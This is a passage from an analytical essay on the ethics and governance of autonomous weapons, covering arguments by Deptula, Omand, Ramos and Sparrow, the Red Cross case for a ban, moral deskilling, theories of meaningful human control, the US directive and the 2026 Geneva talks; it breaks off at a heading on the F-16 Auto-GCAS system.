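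Deptula's best example comes from Iraq, where Iraqi forces had put anti-aircraft weapons close to legally protected sites, expecting the coalition to leave them alone. He ordered attacks with inert bombs, which contain no explosive, and destroyed weapons that the coalition could not lawfully have attacked with explosive ones. The example shows how accuracy can protect civilians, but people chose those targets, so it only supports delegating the guidance of a bomb, which few critics oppose. Deptula also argues that uncrewed aircraft can circle for hours until someone is sure, but a human can use those hours too, so this is not a reason to delegate the choice of target. Only speed and competition with rivals give a reason to delegate that choice.

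Deptula also claims that autonomous weapons cannot be indiscriminate, because by definition they select targets. This does not follow, since a weapon can select targets badly. His premise about experienced operators is also open to doubt. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns that autonomous weapons can be fairly cheap and easy to develop. They may end up with forces that lack his training and access to legal advice.

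In 2014 David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired a commission that thought it impossible to program autonomous weapons to fight on the ground within the Geneva Conventions. The commission thought such weapons could not tell civilians from combatants or judge proportionality, which means weighing expected civilian harm against the military advantage. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, an Engelsberg Ideas essay adapted from a talk he gave in June 2026, Omand says he has changed his mind. Because of generative AI, he now thinks it should be possible to train a machine to act ethically. He also thinks that hypersonic missiles and drone swarms leave people no time to approve each shot. These are separate claims, and a lack of time for human judgement does not make the machine's decision any better.

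Omand argues that a lawful decision to attack consists of trade-offs, such as between military effect and civilian harm. He thinks commanders can give each consideration a weight in advance, and a machine can then apply the weights faster and more consistently than a person under fire. According to Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site reporting on his interview with *The Guardian*, he has six variables in mind and would let people adjust the settings for each operation. The site also notes that he has held senior posts in defence companies and advises an investment firm.

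Suppose, as a much simplified example, that the software attacks if the target's value multiplied by its confidence in the identification exceeds the expected number of civilian deaths multiplied by a weight. A missile launcher has a value of 10, the confidence is 80 per cent, and the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.5. The first product is 8. With a weight of 12 the second is 6, so the software attacks. If the commander raises the weight to 20, the second is 10, and the software does not attack. Anyone who reads the log afterwards can see which weight the commander chose and dispute it, which is seldom possible with a decision that a soldier made in three seconds.

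Chris Cole, the director of the campaign group Drone Wars UK, called Omand's position absurd and dangerous because AI only processes data and cannot make judgements. Omand claims only that machines' trade-offs can reflect the moral reasoning of the people who set them, not that machines are moral agents in any deep sense. Cole's objection therefore also depends on the premise that nobody can put the relevant judgement into a form a machine can apply. Purves and colleagues defend a similar claim. They argue that no set of rules captures everything a person of good judgement would notice, so a machine working from rules will go wrong in cases that the people who wrote them did not foresee.

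That reply was stronger in 2015 than it is now, because current AI systems learn from examples and do not need a complete list of rules. But this helps Omand only partly, because he values explicit weights for being open to inspection. The more a system relies on learned judgement for unusual cases, the less people can learn about its actions by inspecting its weights.

### Ramos on judgement in close combat

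In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on a decision he got wrong to argue for human judgement. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. His snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight to a ricochet. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

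He does not conclude from this that a machine should have decided. He argues that soldiers in close combat must infer intentions from context. A child crouching by a road, for example, may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. Computers match patterns and produce probabilities, but in his words, "AI computes; it does not judge." He therefore thinks people should keep the decision to kill at close range, although they may use information from machines to make it. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. Omand also considers the sea an easier case than a crowded city, so the two differ mainly about fighting on land among civilians.

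The shooting fits awkwardly with Ramos's conclusion, because a trained officer with good information and people he trusted still made the error. Supporters of Arkin could cite the case for their own side. Ramos grants that software combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, which supports his recommendation that people take a machine's advice. A single incident can't show whether a machine with full authority would have done better or worse.

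Ramos argues that machines lack judgement and that more data and computing power will not change this. He infers that they will make worse decisions in close combat, which is a prediction about performance. If a machine distinguished the child at play from the child with a bomb more reliably than soldiers do, this part of his case would fail, whether or not the machine had judgement. For policy purposes, his objection therefore depends on how well machines perform, even if he turns out to be right for decades. Better accuracy would not weaken the part of his case that rests on his call to his commander, because there a person had made the decision and could answer for it.

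### Responsibility gaps

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harms by machines that learn, and so behave in ways that neither their makers nor their operators can predict. Robert Sparrow turned the idea into an argument against autonomous weapons in 2007:

1. Fighting with a weapon is permissible only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
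2. The programmers cannot, because the weapon makes choices that they could not foresee.
3. The commander cannot, because the commander did not control those choices.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Fighting with autonomous weapons is therefore not permissible.

Greater accuracy would make such deaths rarer but would not make anyone responsible for those that remained, so in that respect the objection is one of principle. But if weapons became predictable enough for commanders to foresee what they would do, the third premise would no longer hold.

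Omand rejects that premise and holds the commander who set the weights accountable for a machine's mistake. The launcher example shows a limit of this answer. Suppose the commander chose a cautious weight of 20, but the software mistook a full school for an empty warehouse and predicted no civilian deaths. It would then attack at any weight. The log would show that the commander had weighed civilian lives heavily but the machine had miscounted them. The commander could still be at fault for using software that nobody had tested on schools. But if the software had been tested thoroughly and this was a freak error, Sparrow's problem returns.

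*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) likewise disputes the idea that more autonomous and opaque systems dissolve human responsibility. It argues that AI intensifies a long trend, from artillery to bombers and long-range missiles, of distancing those who use force from those it hits, but does not change the moral structure of war. Officers also answer for soldiers whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. A defender of Sparrow can reply that a soldier who disobeys orders carries part of the blame, but nobody carries that part when the soldier is replaced by a machine. Supporters of meaningful human control try to prevent this gap by requiring that every action be traceable to a person who understands the system.

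The premise about the machine also has critics. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that because military robots will sometimes err, useful ones should be able to interpret and respond to human blame. Such a robot might improve after a reprimand. But if it killed people, their family would probably not feel that anyone had answered for the deaths, just as they would not if the manufacturer had issued a software update.

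Simpson and Müller deny that responsibility is the crucial question. People accept some harms for which nobody is to blame. For example, a patient may die of a very rare side effect even though the doctor, the manufacturer and the regulator all acted with care. If autonomous weapons lowered the risk to civilians and that risk were fairly shared, it would be odd to insist on more deaths so that someone could be blamed for each one. This seems the strongest reply to Sparrow, but it depends on the risk being lower. It also does not justify commanders in delegating to escape blame, a motive that experimenters have studied separately.

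Purves and colleagues also mention a "merit gap", meaning that if a machine performs admirably, there may be nobody to praise. They find this much less worrying than having nobody to blame, and wonder whether that is because praise and blame work differently or because people think about machines inconsistently.

### Dignity and the right reasons

Some critics would object to a machine choosing whom to kill even if it never made a mistake and a general took responsibility for every death. Owuamanam (2026) argues in *The machines must not choose who dies* that a decision about someone's life requires a conscience, regardless of accuracy and reliability. The dignity argument develops this view from two premises: respecting a person as a human being requires that whoever decides to kill them grasp what ending a human life means, and a machine cannot grasp this. It concludes that a machine that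 selects a person to kill wrongs that person, even if they are a lawful target.

The usual reply is that war already ignores dignity in this sense. Gunners who shell a map reference don't see the people there or make decisions about them as individuals. Purves and colleagues acknowledge that bombing, too, often gives people no chance to surrender. If a human who launches a shell understands well enough what killing means, then arguably so does a human who launches an autonomous drone. A villager might well prefer an accurate machine to a soldier with poor aim, even if the soldier fully understands what death means.

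Defenders of the dignity argument can accept that shelling unseen people is also an affront, which would mean condemning a great deal of ordinary warfare. Or they can say that sorting people is worse than not distinguishing among them. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, makes roughly this second argument in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*, a copy of an AFP interview. He says that sensors and algorithms reduce human beings to data, and that this process then decides who lives and who dies. Reasonable people disagree about whether killing a man because his gait or clothes matched a profile is a greater wrong than killing him with a shell, and no test of a weapon could settle the question.

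Purves and colleagues offer a related argument that depends less on the victim's dignity:

1. There is a serious moral reason against assigning life-and-death decisions to something that cannot act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes attitudes, such as believing that something counts in favour of an act, and artificial intelligence cannot have them.
3. There is therefore a serious moral reason against assigning such decisions to autonomous weapons.

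Purves and colleagues support the opening premise with two hypothetical soldiers. One joins up because he wants to kill people of another race, but he attacks only lawful targets. The other feels nothing about killing. Many people would think it wrong for an army to recruit such soldiers on purpose, even if they followed every rule. Purves and colleagues say autonomous weapons resemble the soldier who feels nothing in this respect.

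A sceptic can answer the objection that autonomous weapons do not act for reasons with a dilemma. If a weapon really makes decisions, it is less obvious that it has no reasons. If it does not, it is a tool, and only its users' reasons matter. Purves and colleagues try to hold a middle position, but their landmine example shows how narrow it is. They do not apply the objection to an ordinary mine, because it does not choose whom it kills. The objection would apply to a mine that could tell soldiers from children, although they agree that such a mine would be a moral improvement in that it would spare civilians. Since the objection counts only against the better mine, it cannot be decisive by itself.

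They think the reason against delegation is always present but can be outweighed, and would be if the machines were morally much better than soldiers. An objection in principle therefore need not lead to an absolute ban. They hope the objection largely does not apply to driverless cars, because those cars are safer, thanks to quick reactions and constant attention, and seldom have to choose who dies.

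### The Red Cross's case for a ban

The ICRC's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) urges the world to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people. The ICRC (2022) had already recommended against using autonomous weapons on human beings. It would permit some others, but limit their types of target and the duration, area and scale of their use. *Targeting people* (2019), by the British campaign group Article 36, also argued for prohibiting autonomous attacks on people.

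The ICRC's official papers combine both kinds of objection. A user who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly whom, when or where it will strike. Gisel points out that between activation and firing, a fighter may surrender or fall wounded and so gain the protection of the law, and the weapon may fail to respond. In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) connected this danger with the rule against "no quarter", which forbids fighting so as to leave no survivors. It also feared that police forces would adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows police to use force only as a last resort. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would resolve much of this, but not the moral concerns.

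ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) named three of those concerns: the loss of human agency in decisions to use force, the diffusion of responsibility, and the loss of dignity. It suggested that together they might rule out autonomous anti-personnel weapons and even limit those aimed at objects, depending on the danger to human life. A tank has people inside, and if a machine wrongs a soldier by targeting him on foot, it is hard to see why it may target the tank he is driving. The proposed line between people and objects is easier to defend on practical grounds, because a tank is easier to recognise than a fighter, whom a machine might confuse with a civilian carrying a broom.

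Deptula and Omand also consider a ban unrealistic, because rivals would ignore it or never sign. The ICRC replies that treaties have restricted biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, and that states banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. But the Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions that European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia. The ban on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent, but armies probably lost less by giving up those lasers than they would by giving up a drone that still works when the enemy jams its radio link.

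There may already be little time left for a preventive ban. The August 2026 Reuters report stated that fully autonomous weapons were not known to have been used against people. But two months earlier, Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) had relayed a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a test near Bakhmut two years before, in which ten autonomous quadcopters were instructed to destroy everything they encountered and killed two Russian soldiers. In November, a review conference in Geneva ended without the clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty that the ICRC (2026) had wanted.

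### Moral deskilling

In the 2010s the philosopher Shannon Vallor argued that delegation can harm the people who delegate. Moral judgement, in her view, is a skill that people acquire by practice, much as Aristotle thought. They learn to notice what matters in a situation by facing many situations and living with the consequences of their decisions. If machines take over the decisions, people lose the practice and eventually the skill, which she called moral deskilling.

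Unlike the contingent objections, this one gets stronger as machines improve, because operators have fewer decisions left to make, and almost none when the machine is excellent. It also weakens the case for arrangements that keep people in charge from a distance. Omand's commanders must decide how heavily civilian deaths should count. Today's commanders can draw on years of making or witnessing such decisions, but their successors might have to make the same judgment without ever having decided whether to fire.

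Operators can lose practice at making judgements even when they formally keep the decision. Marijan warns in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that faster targeting may make human judgement "procedural rather than reflective". An officer who approves a target every twenty seconds practises the approval procedure but learns little about when to refuse.

The same may happen outside war. Vallor also discussed robots that look after the sick and elderly, since people learn patience and sympathy partly by caring for others. A manager who lets an AI agent reject job applicants avoids an unpleasant task, but also stops learning how to tell an unusual candidate from a weak one and how to give bad news decently.

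Vallor recognised that technology can build moral skill as well as erode it. Software that settles routine cases could leave a manager more time for difficult ones, and soldiers can practise decisions in simulators without killing anyone. Losing a skill also matters little if nobody will need it again. Her argument is strongest where people must still supervise the machine, set its limits or take over when it fails, because they then need judgement that delegation gives them fewer chances to exercise. How quickly this judgement fades is an empirical question that is hard to answer, because moral judgement is more difficult to measure than a pilot's ability to land by hand.

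## Meaningful human control as a requirement

People who think that humans must stay answerable for machines, or keep practising judgement over them, still have to say how much human involvement is enough. In debates about weapons, the usual answer is "meaningful human control". Roughly, it requires humans to have enough influence over a machine to guide it and to be responsible for what it does. Diplomats, philosophers and engineers all use the phrase, but not always in the same sense.

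### From a campaign phrase to a definition

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, in a paper on British policy. The British government had said that its weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 called for meaningful human control over individual attacks, because a government could otherwise count almost anything as control, even someone pressing a fire button when a computer prompts them to.

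Later that year the group set out what such control would require. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the machine has suggested a particular object, and the likely effects of an attack. A person must start the attack with a positive action, which seems to rule out a machine that fires unless somebody objects. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

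In 2015 more than 3,000 AI experts signed a letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, as van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) recount in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. In the same year Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published a primer on the idea for the think tank CNAS. They started from ordinary weapons. Soldiers have long fired at places they could not see, so a very demanding definition would condemn weapons that nobody had thought of as uncontrolled. They proposed these components:

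- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and armed forces have trained its operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre's version adds testing and training to Article 36's but has no separate component for accountability. It also gives the operator more room to delegate, since a decision about "the use of weapons" can cover several targets. A captain who switches on a ship's anti-missile gun for an hour, knowing what it can do and what is in the sky, might meet this version's requirements without deciding separately on each missile.

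Horowitz and Scharre also noticed that supporters of the phrase "meaningful human control" disagreed about its role. Some thought it merely described how to design and use weapons so that they comply with the existing laws of war. Others thought those laws were insufficient and wanted it to be a new legal principle. Governments were still divided on this in Geneva eleven years later.

### Tracking and tracing

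In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to supply the detailed theory of meaningful human control that they thought policymakers and designers lacked. They borrowed from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who had asked what kind of control makes a person responsible for an action. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, a learner steers right in a car with dual controls, and the instructor would have forced the car right if the learner had not. The learner still controlled the turn, because it came from the learner's own judgement, which responds to reasons. On this view, a person can control an action without being able to change the outcome.

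Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended this account to people and machines acting together, and arrived at two conditions. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. "System" here means the whole arrangement of machines, operators and procedures, however many devices stand between a person and the effect. One way to test for tracking is as follows:

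1. Identify the people whose reasons should guide this use of the system, such as the commander and the lawmakers who set the rules.
2. List the reasons that bear on it, such as the target's military value, the presence of civilians or a fighter's surrender.
3. Change one of these and keep the rest the same. For example, a school bus parks next to the target.
4. Check whether the system's behaviour changes in the way that reason requires.

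The system does not have to pass every time, since people do not either, but it should respond in a regular and understandable pattern.

Tracing requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person involved in designing, deploying or operating it. That person has to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They also have to understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. If there is no such person, a harm may result in a responsibility gap.

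Either condition can hold without the other. A learning system might satisfy tracking by responding well to every reason that matters, but fail tracing because nobody understands how it works or expects to answer for it. An army engineer who lays a landmine may know exactly what it does and accept the blame, which satisfies tracing, but the mine fails tracking because it explodes under soldiers and children alike.

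An operator can press the button without either condition being met. Suppose a drone's software marks a vehicle on a map as "launcher, 94 per cent". The operator gets no picture and has orders to deal with each alert within ten seconds. The operator presses the button, and the vehicle turns out to be a milk tanker. The operator would have pressed it for any vehicle with that label, so adding a person did not make the system respond to any further reasons. Nobody had told the operator that the software confuses tankers with launchers. The strike may still trace back to a commander who knew about these errors and accepted responsibility for them, but that responsibility comes from the commander's decision to use the software and does not depend on the operator pressing the button.

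Control may be meaningful even when nobody intervenes. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a guided torpedo, which only carries out a decision people have already made. Suppose a captain identifies an enemy warship, checks that no other ships are close, knows how the torpedo homes in on its target, and launches it. Nobody touches it for the next six minutes. The captain's understanding satisfies the tracing condition. The torpedo cannot recognise a ferry in its path, but the captain has made sure that this is unlikely to matter. If a ferry crosses that stretch of sea once every 20 hours on average, the chance of one arriving during those six minutes is about 1 in 200.

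The case changes if the captain lays a mine that detects a certain type of ship by its sound and stays active for 30 days, during which about 36 ferries will pass. Whether control is still meaningful depends mostly on how well the mine distinguishes ferries from warships, because the captain's check of the area is out of date within hours. Time limits on autonomous weapons therefore provide much of the control that a human veto would provide elsewhere.

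The two conditions also suggest what to ask operators about their own role, and researchers have applied them to interviews with Tesla drivers.

### From conditions to design rules

An engineer cannot build a car or a weapon from the instruction "track the relevant reasons". In 2023 Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that designers could work towards, and discussed how they apply to automated vehicles and AI used in hiring. The examples in the table illustrate what each property could mean for software that screens job applicants.

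| Property | What it could mean in hiring |
|---|---|
| People have explicitly defined the morally loaded situations in which the system may operate, and it stays within those limits | The software ranks applicants for office jobs, on which the company has tested it, and passes anyone with a gap for illness to a recruiter |
| Humans and AI have appropriate and compatible representations of the task and of each other | The recruiter and the software count the same things as "relevant experience", and the recruiter knows what the ranking leaves out |
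| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | A recruiter who answers for rejections can reverse them and has time to read the files |
| Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people aware of their moral responsibility | A record shows which manager set the cut-off score, and the manager knows that rejected applicants may complain to them |

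The match between responsibility and authority is the most useful of these for an operator, because either can be adjusted to fit the other. If the company cannot give recruiters time to read the files, it should not blame them for the rejections, and someone with more power over the software must take responsibility instead.

*Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) sets out nine principles intended to suit any autonomous technology. Calvert, a transport researcher at Delft, derived them by comparing work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare and by consulting six experts about related concepts. Two of the principles are tracking and tracing, and most of the others concern who exercises control and when.

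Calvert distinguishes proximal control, close to the machine in time and place, from distal control, which people exercise from further away. A driver and a remote supervisor have proximal control over an automated car. Designers, driving instructors, regulators and society have distal control. According to Calvert's principles, a designer should treat all of them and their connections as one system, involve the affected groups in the design, and make it clear what the driver does and what the car does. People should also evaluate the car in use as well as design it carefully, both the car and the people should improve over time, and there should be a backup if control fails. Calvert added the backup, which existing theory did not include.

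Suppose an automated car brakes late for cyclists at dusk. Drivers may learn to take over in the evening, which Calvert calls proximal updating. In distal updating, complaints reach the regulator, which demands a fix, and the manufacturer changes the software. A driver's failure to intervene is therefore only one way control can break down. Counting society as a controller also makes the requirement easier to satisfy, because almost any product that a regulator has approved is then under some human control. The important question is whether that control is strong enough. Calvert cites an earlier scoring method for automated driving that rates how far each person can exercise meaningful control. Tracking is harder to build in, and Calvert's framework leaves much of it to each system's technical design.

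According to Calvert's summary, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini describe three ways for people to keep control of weapons. Under boxed autonomy, a person confines the weapon to an operational box. Under denied autonomy, a person controls every critical event. Under supervised autonomy, a person watches throughout and steps in when necessary. Amoroso and Tamburrini then propose if-then rules that operators can follow without knowing any philosophy. These rules link the weapon's mission, location and way of working to the human control it needs. One such rule could allow supervised autonomy for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, and another could deny autonomy to any weapon that attacks vehicles in a town.

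### Humans make every moral decision

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO set a stricter standard for military teams of people and machines. In their view, meaningful human control means that people make all the moral decisions. Machines may still carry out moral decisions that people made beforehand and handle matters with no moral side, such as how to move. The tracking condition alone would allow a machine to settle a moral question if it responded to the right reasons. The stricter standard forbids this even when the machine's answer is good.

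People also need enough time, information and awareness of the situation to make these decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver never really had control and becomes a scapegoat for bad design. Others call this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

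The standard depends on what counts as a moral decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues define it very broadly, as any decision that affects human values such as life, safety and privacy, including a decision to do nothing. In the river rescue, the vision model raises no alert when its confidence falls below the threshold, and a swimmer may drown as a result. Under this definition, either the model has made a moral decision or the person who set the threshold made it in advance. The same question arises with software that sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile, because people further down the chain may open fire based on its output.

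Van Diggelen and colleagues accept that there is no sharp boundary. They place the torpedo near one end of a spectrum and an uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat near the other, with the listening mine in between. Experts have to judge whether a machine has freedom to interpret its orders, so the rule is less exact than it looks. It is still a clear warning about vague orders. An order to "attack threats" lets the machine decide what a threat is, which gives it much more freedom than an order to "attack the ship at this position".

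People can exercise control before a moral problem arises, when they have more time to think but the facts may still change, or while it is happening, when they have the latest facts but may have no time to think. Van Diggelen and colleagues cite a battlefield case in which Taliban fighters were shooting at American soldiers from the roof of an apartment building, and the soldiers did not know whether families were inside. They could destroy the building, approach it and aim at the fighters, or withdraw. A commander writing orders the day before could hardly have made that choice for them, because so much can depend on late information.

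Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and leaving last-minute adjustments to people on the spot. But they also say that armed forces want autonomous machines because radio links fail, events move too fast, and there are too many machines for the available operators. These are the situations in which people find it hardest to make last-minute adjustments. A force that takes the strict standard seriously would then have to give such machines narrow orders or keep them out of places like the apartment building.

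### Disputes over the requirement

Critics have called "meaningful" vague since the phrase appeared. Horowitz and Scharre themselves warned against continuing to use the phrase without agreeing on what it means. Supporters can answer that law already relies on standards such as "reasonable care", which courts make precise case by case. The if-then rules for weapons also show that the phrase can be defined precisely. The comparison with law is weaker in diplomacy, where no court is likely to settle what the phrase means and each government can pick the reading that suits its weapons.

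Herman Veluwenkamp (2022) found an ambiguity in the tracking condition. The reasons a system should track could be motivating reasons, which actually move a person, or normative reasons, which really count in favour of an action. The two differ when an operator has bad motives. Suppose a commander wants to kill any man from a certain village. A drone that tracked the commander's motivating reasons would help with the killing, and the commander would have very effective control over it. A drone that tracked normative reasons would not help, and it would then be unclear in what sense the commander controls it.

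Veluwenkamp also argued that a designer can be in control as well as an operator, by building the system to act as the designer's moral proxy. A drone that refuses the commander's order might be carrying out its designer's judgement. That would explain who is in control, but not whose reasons should take priority when designer and operator disagree. In driving, Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arranged people's reasons on a scale from proximal ones, such as a driver's wish to overtake, to distal ones, such as society's norms. The scale helps designers find conflicts but does not rank the reasons. Laws can settle some of these conflicts, for example by requiring a car to obey the speed limit even if its driver is late. This objection is harder to meet than vagueness because better engineering cannot settle such conflicts.

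Merel Ekelhof (2019) objected that much of the discussion focuses on one operator and one weapon, while armed forces spread control over many people. For example, an analyst identifies a building, a planner estimates the civilian harm, a lawyer reviews the plan, a commander approves it, and a pilot releases a bomb on the coordinates without seeing the building. Control that looks thin when only the pilot is considered may be thorough across the whole process. Van Diggelen and colleagues likewise cite an analysis that divides the chain into 24 stages, from the political decision to go to war to the attack.

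Calvert meets this objection by including distal control in the framework. But when several people share control, it can be hard to see that nobody has it. The analyst may assume that the planner will check for a school, while the planner assumes that the analyst already has. Each does part of the job, but nobody knows enough to stop the attack. The tracing condition guards against this if it requires one person to understand what the whole arrangement can do, but it is much weaker if separate people can each have part of that understanding.

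Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human certification (2019). She argued that people make mistakes when they work with automation, that machines already outperform them at various tasks, and that a rigorous process should certify such machines to take over those tasks. Supervision can also add errors. Suppose certified software identifies 1,000 vehicles and gets 10 wrong. A supervisor corrects 5 of these but wrongly overrules the software on 20 of the other 990 vehicles, so the total rises from 10 errors to 25. The supervisor may still be worth having if overruling the software always means holding fire, because missing 20 launchers might do less harm than the 5 attacks on civilians that the supervisor prevents.

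Calvert replies that certification belongs within meaningful human control, since the certifier is one of the people to whom a system's actions trace back. That is true, but the dispute is not only about words. Cummings wanted fewer people supervising machines that do better alone, and whether the supervisor should stay depends on performance, which experiments can measure, not on whether the certifier counts as a controller. Certification is also difficult. Citing a review by Skeete (2021), Calvert reports that engineers have no established methods for testing such systems rigorously enough to find their errors, and that predicting their performance in changing conditions remains a major challenge. Until such methods exist, a certificate may show only that a weapon did well on a test range.

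### The American standard

The US Department of Defense avoids the phrase "meaningful human control". Its 2012 directive on autonomy in weapon systems, revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. It also said that the standard requires broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control of it.

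The captain with the torpedo would meet this standard. The captain with the mine probably could too, if the commander had thought carefully about where to lay it and for how long, though Article 36 would object that nobody decides on the individual attack. The drone operator with ten seconds and no picture is a harder case for the directive. Its defenders could point to the commander's judgment in setting up the procedure, but its critics could say that nobody exercised judgment about that vehicle.

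The directive sets more requirements than the word "appropriate" suggests, including realistic testing, training, and interfaces that trained operators can understand. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. Some types are exempt from this review, including supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive it when the military need is urgent. These rules unsurprisingly resemble Horowitz and Scharre's components, since Scharre had led the working group that drafted the original directive.

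The biggest remaining difference concerns weapons for which no level of human judgment seems adequate. A treaty requiring meaningful human control would forbid such a weapon, whereas the directive contains no such ban and relies on officials to refuse approval. They may well refuse, but they work for the same Department that is seeking the weapon.

The American standard may soon change, since the Pentagon's 90-day period for updating its policy ended by the end of September 2026. In July, Tan argued for updating the directive's definitions rather than overhauling them.

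### What governments agreed in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes the treaty that many governments and campaigners want. The treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and would require meaningful human control over all others.

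The group of government experts preparing the ground used different words. Its draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which joins the American noun to the campaigners' noun. The draft listed measures that would give the phrase some content:

- A human assesses the legal obligations, in particular the effects of letting the weapon identify, select and attack targets.
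- The people responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change the parameters of its mission without human intervention, including by learning during the mission.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, or it can destroy or deactivate itself.

The draft would restrict the 30-day mine through its limits on duration, and it also asked states to counter automation bias. A later version required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross said that testing and adequate predictability were essential to making human control meaningful.

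The experts adopted their final report in early September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report affirmed the need for human control and judgment but no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability or ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. Several of these cuts directly affect the two philosophical conditions. An attack is hard to trace to someone who understood the weapon if nobody can explain or predict the weapon's behaviour, and a weapon that responds only to legal reasons may ignore moral ones. However, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the report still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances, according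 to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript.

The report also settled a question about delegating the choice of target. According to a United Nations transcript of the group's last day, the chair explained that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the attackers have picked out themselves, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category and the machine finds the targets, the weapon counts as autonomous. The American directive makes nearly the same distinction between four tanks on a certain road and any tank of a given model.

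Governments accepted the passage on control but interpreted it differently. Turkey said on that last day that the passage created no legal standard beyond the existing laws of war and did not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Horowitz and Scharre described two camps in 2015, and Turkey belongs to the one that sees nothing new in the requirement. At the preparatory meeting, Russia agreed that human control matters but said that each state should decide its form, as the United Nations transcript shows. Austria wanted humans always to remain in control and warned against many different national interpretations.

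By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, which was a majority of the parties but not enough under the consensus rule. Alabama Public Radio's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia delayed the start of the November review conference by objecting to the agenda, and that the United States then proposed five years of talks on nonbinding guidelines. The Red Cross wanted binding rules drafted within a year.

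Governments reached the compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. They will spend two years working on a possible agreement, with 2028 as the target. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate says "develop" according to Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, or "elaborate" according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty.

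Governments did not decide whether the rules will be binding, or which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate. The conference's president, Julien Thoni, expects the next two years of work to clarify the second question, according to Yeni Safak. Until governments agree on more, an operator's duty to keep control of an autonomous weapon depends on the existing laws of war and on how the operator's government interprets them.

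## Reasons operators give in interviews

Many operators decide for themselves whether to leave a machine switched on, and researchers have asked some of them for their reasons. One of the most detailed cases is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) of the American F-16 fighter. It takes the controls without the pilot's permission and flies the aircraft for a few seconds, which pilots could easily resent.

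### How Auto-GCAS takes control

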